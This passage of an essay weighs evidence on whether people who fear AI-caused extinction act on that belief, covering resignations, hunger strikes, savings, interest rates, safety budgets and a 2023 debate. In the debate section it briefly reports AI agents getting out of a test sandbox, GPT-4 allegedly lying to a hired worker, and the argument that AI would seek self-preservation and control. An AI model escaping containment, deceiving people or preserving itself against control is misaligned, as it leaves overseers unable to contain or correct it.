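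Leaving has also become easier since 2024. Someone who quits with a warning can now expect journalists to call and non-profits to offer work, so each new resignation is slightly weaker evidence that the person believes the warning.

### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 three campaigners went on hunger strike against the race to build superintelligence. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protested outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet ended his after a little over two weeks.

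Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies agreed to stop too. Hassabis could have said this without losing ground to a rival, so the race between companies was no reason to refuse. The strikes ended without the commitments the campaigners had asked for.

Going without food for weeks is painful and dangerous, and very few people would do it for a belief they were faking. The strikers also had no shares in an AI company that might gain value from frightening stories, which rules out marketing as an explanation for their talk of extinction. But people have starved themselves for causes on opposite sides of the same conflict, so a hunger strike shows only that the strikers are sincere, not that they are right about AI.

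### Why the same p(doom) can lead to different choices

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and their work there lowers that risk by 10 in a million. If they left to evaluate AI models from outside the company, their new work would lower the risk by 3 in a million, and the company would hire someone else to do their old job. The best choice depends on how much their replacement would lower the risk.

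| Reduction in extinction risk, per million | Good replacement | Poor replacement |
|---|---|---|
| If the researcher stays | 10 | 10 |
| If the researcher leaves | 3 outside + 8 from the replacement = 11 | 3 outside + 5 from the replacement = 8 |
| Better choice | Leave (8,000 more lives saved in expectation) | Stay (16,000 more lives saved in expectation) |

Two people who agree on the 10% can make opposite choices because they disagree about who would take over.

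Benton and Hubinger shared a fear and an employer but chose differently. Benton left in late August to join METR because he thought the public would never support restraining AI without seeing what was happening inside the companies. He describes former colleagues as torn between stopping, which would mean "less conscientious people take their place", and taking part in something that might do enormous harm.

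The case for staying is weaker for someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did. Their work may add to the danger, and a replacement would add to it in the same way, so leaving should lower the risk slightly or leave it unchanged. The main exception is someone who thinks their company is the most careful one and has to stay ahead. Yet TIME points out that many of the most prominent people to leave with public warnings had worked on safety, most likely because people who fear AI tend to choose safety work, so fewer capabilities researchers are worried enough to leave.

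Influence from inside AI companies is harder to measure. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, found that its teams were becoming more isolated from each other and that it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks. But insiders can make a warning more credible. Lichtenberg lists public support from Hubinger and Marks among the factors that distinguished Coxon's resignation from earlier ones. Because they had stayed, they could confirm his account as current employees.

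Some researchers stay for a more ambitious reason. Goedecke describes people who expect the first superintelligent AI to be able to stop every rival project, so that humanity's future depends on who builds it. If they are right, a job at the most careful company could be among the most important in the world. This argument holds only if AI capability jumps very suddenly. Christiano, the best-known advocate of the view that progress will be more gradual, still went back to OpenAI, citing a risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term.

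### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might push humanity towards the brink. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

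Safety work can even speed up the race, since customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask. But safety researchers who quit will delay a model only if the company can't release it without them. Otherwise it will come out at about the same time with fewer safeguards. OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024 and kept releasing more capable models, which is some evidence that departures don't delay releases much.

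Bengio is more persuasive about self-deception because he describes his own. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He believed this because he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved. After ChatGPT was released, he could no longer believe it.

People at AI companies face the same temptation, and they also have very high pay and friends at work. Someone with unvested shares has a strong incentive to believe they can influence the company from within. That belief may still be right, and people who leave can deceive themselves too, because someone who has given up a fortune will want to believe the sacrifice mattered. Bengio also has an interest, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he says in his letter that it needs people like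 his readers. Researchers can check their reasoning by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as their company releasing a model over its safety team's objections. Someone who can't think of anything has probably stopped weighing whether to stay.

Coxon told TIME that many of his colleagues stayed in their jobs out of something closer to fatalism. They accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Under the rule, this behavior is consistent with a high p(doom).

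But fatalism can be wrong for a group even when it is reasonable for each member. Suppose that one resignation would achieve almost nothing, but that 1,000 researchers leaving together would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 80,000 for each person who left. Researchers could each promise to leave on the condition that enough others did too. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* showed that they could organise on that scale, although signing did not commit them to leaving. Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, thinks that the companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

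### How common are these choices?

Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at frontier AI companies since 2023. Working out how often people act on fears about safety would also require knowing how many had the same fears and stayed. Journalists rarely write about people who quietly keep their jobs. They also miss those who leave without saying why or who turn down an offer from an AI company because they fear what it is building.

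Kokotajlo gave the nearest thing to a rate when he told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of human-level AI had left that year. He couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building such AI and wasn't ready for it. The figure also covers only one small group in an unusually turbulent year, just after the board had fired and rehired Altman.

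Across the whole field, though, few researchers who see a substantial risk from AI seem to work on reducing it. Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical research. Grace and colleagues tried to contact about 18,500 researchers for their 2023 survey. Even if all 600 had been in that group, they would have made up only 3% of it, whereas 38% of those who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. So probably no more than about one in 12 of the researchers who saw a risk of that size worked on reducing it. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are two years apart and many people do some safety research alongside other work.

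Donations are even harder to interpret. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. But a pledge costs little until the donor pays it, and people can give generously to global health or education without fearing extinction.

A proper estimate would require tracking everyone at a frontier AI company who reports a high p(doom) and comparing how often they leave with how often their less worried colleagues do. The comparison matters because people often change jobs for other reasons. If a tenth of employees leave in an ordinary year, about 117 of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have left by the following summer even if none did so because of the danger.

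## What savings, spending and asset prices show

People who can do nothing about AI still have to decide how much to save. If they expect everyone to die soon, they have less reason to put money aside. If millions of people saved less for this reason, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. So interest rates might reveal fear of extinction even among people who can't show it by quitting a job in AI.

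### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Suppose a person can spend $100 today or lend it for a year. They expect the same income next year and don't mind waiting. If they are certain to survive, they will lend at any real interest rate (the rate after inflation) above zero.

Now add a 1% chance that everyone dies during the year. A loan at 0% is worth only $99 to the lender in expectation, so they will want $101.01 back, which is a rate of 1.01%. If d is the yearly chance of extinction and r is the lowest rate they will accept, then

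(1 − d) × (1 + r) = 1, or r = d / (1 − d).

Ordinary death has a weaker effect, because people also save for their children. Extinction would kill the children too.

The table shows how much real rates would rise if every investor held a given belief.

| Belief | Yearly chance | Rise in real rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of extinction within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.05 points |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 1.06 points |
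| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 7.2 points |
| 99% within ten years | 37% | 58 points |

The first row is roughly the median AI researcher's estimate in 2023, which also covered severe disempowerment. Its effect would be too small for anyone to detect in the bond market. If every investor shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, the effect on interest rates would be visible, but many other things also move rates by a point.

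### What the level of interest rates suggests

Expecting to be rich has the same effect as expecting to be dead, since people who will soon have plenty of money don't need to save either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, combine the two in a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg,

where ρ covers impatience and the chance of death, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which some economists think AI could bring, gives 31%.

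In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues applied this reasoning to forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. They assumed a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, rising to 4% later, and a 15% chance that the AI would kill everyone when it came. Their model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI never arrived. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They inferred that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake.

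The argument has weakened since then, because rates have risen. The 10-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, and it reached 2.95% in December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). That rise is slightly more than we would expect if every investor had gone from dismissing extinction to giving it a 10% chance within ten years. But Halperin gave more ordinary explanations in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thought that borrowing to build data centres was probably adding to it. Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect on rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

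Even much higher interest rates wouldn't show whether investors feared extinction, because investors who expected AI to make them much richer would also save less. When Chow and colleagues raised the assumed chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, their predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Low rates would be more informative if the formula were reliable, because they would count against people expecting either faster growth or extinction. The evidence that expected growth raises rates is fair. Using forecasts from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a percentage point on average. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. The evidence that expecting extinction raises rates comes from studies of individuals. People who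 learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Expected growth from AI may also fail to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If expecting growth can lower rates, it could hide a rise caused by fear of extinction.

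Investors may not have thought about extinction. The usual reply is that a few well-informed traders are enough to correct a price, because they profit from other people's mistakes. Someone who thinks rates are too low can bet against government bonds, and Paul Christiano has written that he did so. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated inflation-protected bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit.

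But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. A trader who expects a sudden AI takeover can't profit from being right, so has no reason to correct the price. Rates could therefore stay low even if some of the best-informed investors expected extinction. Still, with rates this low, it is very unlikely that most investors see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, since that would add about seven percentage points to rates.

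### What happens to bonds when companies release new models

Looking at changes over a few weeks removes some of the other influences on interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around the release of new models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

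Yields (the returns that bonds offer buyers) fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi judged whether a release was good or bad news about the speed of progress by checking whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer and changed little around the other 13.

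Andrews and Farboodi infer that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their result is some evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. But if faster progress had made those investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen.

In the simplest economic model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The extreme-outcome reading is hard to believe. The falls add up to 2.93 points over 30 releases, so the yearly chance must have started at least that high. That would have meant about a 26% chance of an extreme outcome within a decade, at a time when most investors had barely heard of ChatGPT.

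Comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds is a more direct test. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not affect their relative price. The relative price did change for longer-dated bonds, so something else must have contributed.

Other economists have suggested reasons for the fall in yields. AI could enrich people who save most of what they gain, and their extra savings would push yields down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that the fall need not mean pessimism about growth. In one version of their argument, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which counts against this explanation. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed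 AI* (2025) reports that yields instead rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of releases suggests. Many of the release dates are close together. After correction for testing many bonds, the overall result is significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release but not over 30. For now, the study is better evidence of how investors respond to AI news than of whether they fear extinction.

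### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

The closest historical test comes from the Cold War. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1982) suggested that Americans saved less when nuclear war seemed more likely, because they expected shorter lives. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of saving since the Second World War and found a large effect, but warned that his tests were not conclusive. Fear of war and the saving rate could both have followed other changes over those decades.

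Slemrod then compared 20 rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*. In the early 1980s, countries where more people thought a world war was likely saved less. He estimated that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought so went with a 4.1 percentage point fall in the private saving rate.

That seems too large to be a direct effect. Suppose people save 10% of their income on average. If a tenth of them became so afraid that they stopped saving, the saving rate would fall by only one percentage point. Either fear also rose among people who didn't tell pollsters that war was likely, or the more fearful countries saved less for other reasons.

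Surveys of individuals avoid this problem. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues mistakenly reports that the more fearful people saved more.

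These studies suggest that fear of a shared catastrophe can affect ordinary financial decisions, although none of them could vary people's fear experimentally. Nuclear war is also an imperfect comparison for extinction, because many people would expect survivors. Someone who expects to survive a disaster may save more to prepare for it, so fear of certain extinction should reduce saving more consistently than fear of nuclear war.

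The same kind of survey would work for AI. It could ask people what their p(doom) is, how much they save, and whether they have changed their plans for retirement or children. It would also need to ask whether they expect AI to take their job, since that is a good reason to save more.

### Pensions and bets on doom

The psychologist Paul Bloom has described meeting a computer scientist who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. He avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that the man's views made no difference to how he lived.

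Suppose someone has $1 million to divide between the next ten years and retirement, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing. If they are certain to survive, they should save half. The table shows how much they should save if extinction might come before they retire.

| Chance of extinction before retirement | Amount to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 |
| 10% | $474,000 |
| 50% | $333,000 |
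| 99% | $10,000 |

A person with a p(doom) of 10% should save only about 5% less than someone who isn't worried. Other people wouldn't notice a difference that small, so an AI researcher's pension is weak evidence that they aren't really worried.

A 99% chance of extinction, however, doesn't justify saving as much as before, because money spent now brings enjoyment whether or not humanity survives. Savings matter only if it does, and planning for that possibility is a good reason to keep some. Someone who was more worried about being poor in old age might still keep $91,000 of the million (with a curvature of 2 in Jones's model), but not $500,000.

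People with very high estimates of extinction risk may still have reasons to live normally. Their families may not share their views, officials are more likely to listen to people who live conventionally, and they may prefer to spend their money on preventing the disaster. These reasons can explain much of this behaviour, but someone who says 99% and has changed nothing about their finances probably doesn't believe that figure in the way they believe everyday facts such as their bank balance.

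A loan avoids the problem that nobody can collect winnings after extinction, because the borrower gets the money first. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year. If they borrow $10 at no interest, they will repay $5 on average, so they should want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives until 2030. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at a real rate of 2%, the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 35%. His willingness to bet fits his stated views, but the sum is far too small to be a costly signal.

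Few people could bet on extinction by borrowing on a large scale. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction within a decade gains only about one percentage point a year from borrowing, and the interest rate on most personal loans is far more than one point above the safe rate. If they borrow heavily and extinction doesn't happen, they could also lose their home. So refusing to bet is only weak evidence that someone is insincere when they state a moderate probability, but it becomes stronger evidence as the stated probability rises and the loan terms improve.

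### How much would it be worth spending?

Charles Jones, who weighed extinction against prosperity in *A.I. Dilemma*, has also estimated what society should pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that comes to about $5,000 per person each year, or at least 5% of national income.

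The 5% is an upper limit for a 1% risk, because it assumes that the spending removes all of it. If the money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the most worth paying would be about 1% of national income. Jones therefore builds a fuller model in which the level of risk and the returns to spending can vary. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% a year, even with no weight on future generations.

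The recommended spending varies widely with the assumptions. An investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that one version of Jones's model recommends spending 5.9% of national income if the spending can cut the risk by a fifth rather than a half. Adding concern for children and grandchildren raises the recommendation to 29.5%. Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research would remove, so these figures are best treated as examples of how plausible assumptions can justify very large budgets.

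Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of its national income, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At that rate, a 1% risk would justify about 13% of one year's income, or 0.7% a year for 20 years. The annual figure is lower than Jones's 5%, but it is based on what a country actually did.

Actual spending on AI safety is much smaller, though no one has a precise total. If the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 cost $400,000 each, the total would be $440 million a year. Companies also spend on computing power for safety research. Anthropic's share alone might exceed $1 billion a year at its 2026 rate, so $5 billion is a generous guess for the whole field.

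| Annual amount | Dollars |
|---|---|
| 5% of American national income | $1.5 trillion |
| Capital spending by the five largest US technology firms, 2026 forecast | About $760 billion |
| Capital spending by the same firms, 2025 | $380 billion |
| 1% of American national income | $290 billion |
| AI safety, generous guess | $5 billion |
| AI safety, staff only | $0.44 billion |

The investment figures come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud services, but the firms are probably still investing over 100 times as much as the world spends on AI safety. Wachter and Wachter think the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. That the firms invest despite that risk is evidence that they expect AI to be very profitable, which is compatible with any view about extinction.

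Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that Jones's recommendation is more than 1,000 times current spending. That multiple is probably too high for 2026 if we include what companies spend on their own models. If the $5 billion guess is right, spending would have to rise about 58-fold to reach 1% of American income.

### Low spending and public goods

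Low spending doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care, because safety from extinction is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay.

Suppose that $1 billion of safety research would lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $100 to each American, or $34 billion to all 340 million of them. Sharing the cost equally would take about $3 each, so everyone should want the government to tax them and fund the research. But someone who donates $1,000 on their own pays for only a millionth of the research and gets a hundredth of a cent in benefit, so a selfish person would give nothing even if they were terrified of extinction.

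Companies face a similar problem, because most of the people whom their safety research might save are not their customers or shareholders. Small countries do too. Denmark has about six million people, so its own share of the benefit in this example would be about $600 million, which is less than the $1 billion it would have to pay if it acted alone. The United States would gain by paying the full amount itself, since its own benefit would be 34 times the cost.

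The public-good problem therefore explains low donations better than it explains low government spending, because governments exist partly to fund public goods such as armies and flood defences. Governments may doubt that more money would help, and a sudden 58-fold increase would certainly be wasteful when so few people are trained to do the work. But that doesn't explain why governments aren't paying to train many more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a separate economic model and also concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, although its results are extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk.

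People in Coleman and colleagues' first American sample wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, but it is easy to choose a large percentage when respondents don't have to pay it. It would be better to ask people whether they would each pay a tax of $850 a year, about 1% of American income, if everyone else had to pay too. People who refused to donate but agreed to the tax would be showing concern about extinction that doesn't appear in their private spending.

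## How each side misreads the other

People who donate little to AI safety may still care about extinction enough to gladly pay a tax to prevent it, but someone who saw only their donations might conclude that they don't care. People who argue about AI often make this kind of mistake about each other, because they can see what their opponents do but have to guess what those opponents believe, value and think they can change.

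### The Munk debate

Four researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto on 22 June 2023, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led the call for a six-month pause that spring. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

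Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 92% said they could change their minds. Few seem to have done so. The final vote moved slightly towards LeCun and Mitchell, but most of the audience still supported the motion, and a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought the change might be within the margin of error.

The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, interviewed all four speakers just before the debate. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it with making jet engines reliable. He said that if nobody could make advanced AI safe, "we're just not going to build it", as engineers in the 1950s gave up on nuclear-powered cars. Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already made companies ignore decades of advice to be careful.

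These two views can fit the same beliefs about the technology. Imagine that AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people do little to make it safe, and a 1% chance if they do a lot. Someone who is 98% sure that people will do a lot should put the overall risk at

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 2%.

Someone who thinks it could go either way should put it at about 26%. The first person and the second disagree only about how people will respond, though the first may say that AI poses no great threat and the second that it does. A forecast like the first can also undermine itself, because people who find it reassuring may not do the work it depends on.

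LeCun and his opponents also disagreed about the technology. LeCun expected that machines would not want to dominate anyone unless engineers gave them that desire. Bengio replied that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise.

The speakers spent time on when human-level AI would arrive, though the motion didn't mention a date. A dam that will fail in 40 years is already a threat to the town below it, and Bengio made the same point when he said he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away. The two opponents of the motion disagreed on timing. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* points out that Mitchell contradicted LeCun by arguing that nobody was likely to build uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future.

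LeCun agreed with part of the case for the motion. He told The Hub that language models like ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if companies could reach human-level intelligence by making them bigger. But he didn't think this would work, and bet that such models would disappear within five years. Three and a half years later, frontier AI companies still build on them. He also expected engineers to develop smarter systems gradually inside a "sandbox", where they could turn them off. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, which is some evidence against relying on a sandbox.

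Mitchell objected to a news report that GPT-4 had hired and lied to a human worker. She investigated and found that a person had guided the model at every step. Her correction was fair in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the agents that companies now leave to work alone for hours.

Much of the rest was about what to do. Tegmark wanted a pause, while LeCun expected good people with powerful AI to defeat bad people with powerful AI. Mitchell worried that talking about extinction could do harm by distorting how people think about AI and depriving them of some of its benefits. None of this bears directly on whether the threat exists, since someone can think it does and still oppose a pause.

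| Question | Who disagreed | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Will people make AI safe in time? | LeCun against Bengio and Tegmark | Probability |
| Could human-level AI arrive within a few decades? | Mitchell against the other three | Probability |
| Should companies pause? | Tegmark against LeCun | What to do |
| Does talk of extinction do harm? | Mitchell against Bengio and Tegmark | What to do |
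| Would extinction be terrible? | Apparently nobody | Value |

The speakers also had theories about why their opponents were wrong. Tegmark spoke of "risk denialism" and compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people refuse to worry about an approaching comet. LeCun said the idea that a machine could suddenly become superintelligent was science fiction, and Mitchell thought some researchers wanted to believe their work would change humanity's fate. Remarks like these make one side look foolish, but they wouldn't show how dangerous AI is even if they were all true.

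A table in the write-up of the debate listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. A commenter, apparently Bengio, explained that the figure was actually the chance that superhuman AI would be developed. He said it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Mitchell told The Hub that it was "great marketing" to say that an AI system is powerful enough to destroy humanity. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, developed the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He points out that AI companies are spending enormous sums and need to convince people that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe everyone out.

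Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio's answer is that a warning can be true and still help to sell the product, "intentional or not". Many people made a cruder charge, that the warnings are only marketing. This relies on several premises:

- People who thought AI might kill everyone would stop building it.
- The people giving the warnings haven't stopped.
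- The warnings make their companies more valuable.
- Nothing else explains the warnings as well.

The second premise is true of people like Amodei, but not of Coxon, who resigned, or of Bengio, who has no AI company shares to promote. The first is false, because someone can fear AI and still build it, expecting that a less careful rival will if they don't. Goedecke adds that many researchers see building superintelligent AI carefully as part of the solution, because they think humanity can't survive in the long run without its help.

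People who are worried about AI also make the mistake in the first premise. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* infers that AI organisations think the risk is much lower than safety researchers do, because the organisations are going "full speed ahead". So some observers take the companies' conduct as proof that the warnings are fake, and others as proof that the companies aren't worried. Unless Amodei is lying, his estimate of up to 25% fits neither reading.

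The third premise is partly true. Fear may impress investors, but it seems a poor way to sell chatbots to a public that already dislikes AI. Companies' television advertisements show AI organising book clubs and writing fan letters. Serazio studied more than 70 of these commercials and found themes including efficiency and helping people run a business.

The history is evidence against the fourth premise. In 1951, decades before anyone had an AI product to sell, Alan Turing expected that people would gradually lose control to machines, as Tegmark told The Hub. Goedecke dates the expression p(doom) to around 2010. He is a useful witness because he is sure that the people who warn about the danger are sincere, even though he finds it too silly to believe.

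The charge is partly right, because a warning is weaker evidence of fear when it also helps the speaker. Suppose 60% of executives who fear extinction warn about it publicly, and 30% of those who don't fear it do the same because investors like such talk. An observer who started out undecided should be 67% confident that an executive who gives a warning is afraid. If warnings were bad for business and only 5% of unworried executives gave them, the observer should be 92% confident. A warning is still evidence of fear as long as worried executives give warnings more often than unworried ones.

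Serazio's own version also holds if the executive is sincere, because a sincere executive can still exaggerate what their product can do, and investors can reward a warning whatever its motive. That is a good reason to give more weight to the evidence behind a warning than to the feelings of the person giving it.

### "If you really believed it"

Goedecke also describes some readers of Coxon's post who thought that nobody could really believe AI might kill everyone, because a believer would attack data centres instead of posting online. Unlike the marketing charge, this accusation also applies to campaigners who have never worked for an AI company.

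The argument that believing AI could cause human extinction leads to violence rests on three weak assumptions: that violence would reduce the danger, that reducing the danger would justify violence, and that anyone who accepted both points would act on them.

Violence would probably make the danger worse. Many companies in several countries are developing AI, so the research would continue elsewhere after an attack. An attack would also turn the public against everyone who wants AI to slow down, and give companies a good excuse to tell outsiders even less about their work. People who fear extinction mostly want laws and international agreements, which need broad support. Polls suggest that most Americans already want slower development, so campaigners have a lot of public support to lose.

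Most people also think it is wrong to kill or injure someone to prevent a harm that might never happen. A person who puts the risk at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't come and the victims will have suffered for nothing. Even someone who judges acts only by their consequences has reason to accept a firm rule against violence. Many people have been certain that a disaster was coming and have been wrong. If everyone felt free to use violence because of their own forecast, those who were mistaken would do terrible harm.

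People don't treat a lack of violence as proof that other fears are insincere. Americans who were more afraid of nuclear war in 1990 planned to save less, and it would be wrong to conclude that they weren't afraid because hardly any of them attacked missile bases. Popularising this test of sincerity is also dangerous, because frightened people could conclude that only a crime would prove they are serious.

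A more modest version of the charge is reasonable. A belief that everyone may soon die should usually change how a person lives, unless they are sure that nothing they do will matter. The change could be a lawful one, to their job, donations, vote or savings. Coxon's resignation, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the hunger strikes would all pass this test. If someone says extinction is nearly certain but hasn't changed any of these things, we have good reason to doubt that they believe it.

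### Mistaking disagreement for indifference

Worried people make the reverse mistake when they assume that anyone who does nothing about AI must not care. Tegmark complained that many researchers had been flippant about the risk. Some probably had, but LeCun doesn't seem indifferent, though he may be badly overconfident. He told The Hub that he had thought a great deal about how to design AI to be safe. "It occupies my mind, but I have a solution," he said, although he admitted that he hadn't built it and didn't know whether it would work.

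People misread each other easily because they tend to judge other people's choices using their own probabilities. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 20% expects 1.6 billion deaths on average, so a colleague who won't spend an afternoon on the problem seems callous. If the colleague puts the risk at one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and an afternoon's work would prevent almost none of them. The colleague may be wrong about the probability but isn't ignoring 1.6 billion expected deaths.

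People also differ in what they value. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects AI to cure their diseases may oppose delaying AI in order to save lives. A person who gives future generations full weight can see that opposition as reckless.

Many researchers may have no settled probability of catastrophe. They tend to set aside a possibility until they see direct evidence for it, and only think of a number when a survey asks for one. When half of a sample gives at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, some of those researchers may go to work each day believing they could help to kill everyone, but others probably stopped thinking about the question as soon as they had answered it. Readers of the survey can therefore overestimate how many researchers hold that belief.

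*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's technology and security research centre CSET, uses a die to show how even careful people can get different numbers from the same evidence. Suppose you know that one side of the die has a star, two sides don't, and the other three are hidden. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because four sides might have one. If a sceptic says 1/6 and a worried person says 4/6, they may think they disagree about the die when they have answered different questions.

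### Careful predictions and careful decisions

Mitchell told The Hub that because extinction is such an extreme outcome, we have to be "really careful in putting forth that scenario". Bengio said the missing ingredients of human-level AI might be a few years or decades away, and asked, "can we take a chance?" Both were urging caution, Mitchell about what to predict and Bengio about what to do.

Yudkowsky explained the difference in 2001 with the example of a toll bridge. A careful accountant assumes that only half the expected number of drivers will use the bridge, so that the owners don't count on money they may never receive. A careful engineer assumes that ten times as many will use it, and that most will be driving heavy lorries. They make opposite assumptions because they are guarding against different mistakes.

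Scientists learn to be careful about what they claim, because a researcher who makes dramatic claims on thin evidence will soon lose their reputation. But a claim can be too uncertain to publish as a finding and still be a good reason to take precautions. A worried person who hears "there is no good evidence that AI will escape our control" may think the speaker is recommending that we carry on as we are, when the speaker may only be describing the evidence.

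Worried people can still be wrong about what to do. An engineer can strengthen a bridge for a known cost, but people disagree about how much we would lose by slowing AI. Even people who agree that we should be careful have to decide how likely a danger must be before it justifies a particular sacrifice. Otherwise, anyone could demand action by inventing a frightening enough story.

### AI ethics and AI safety

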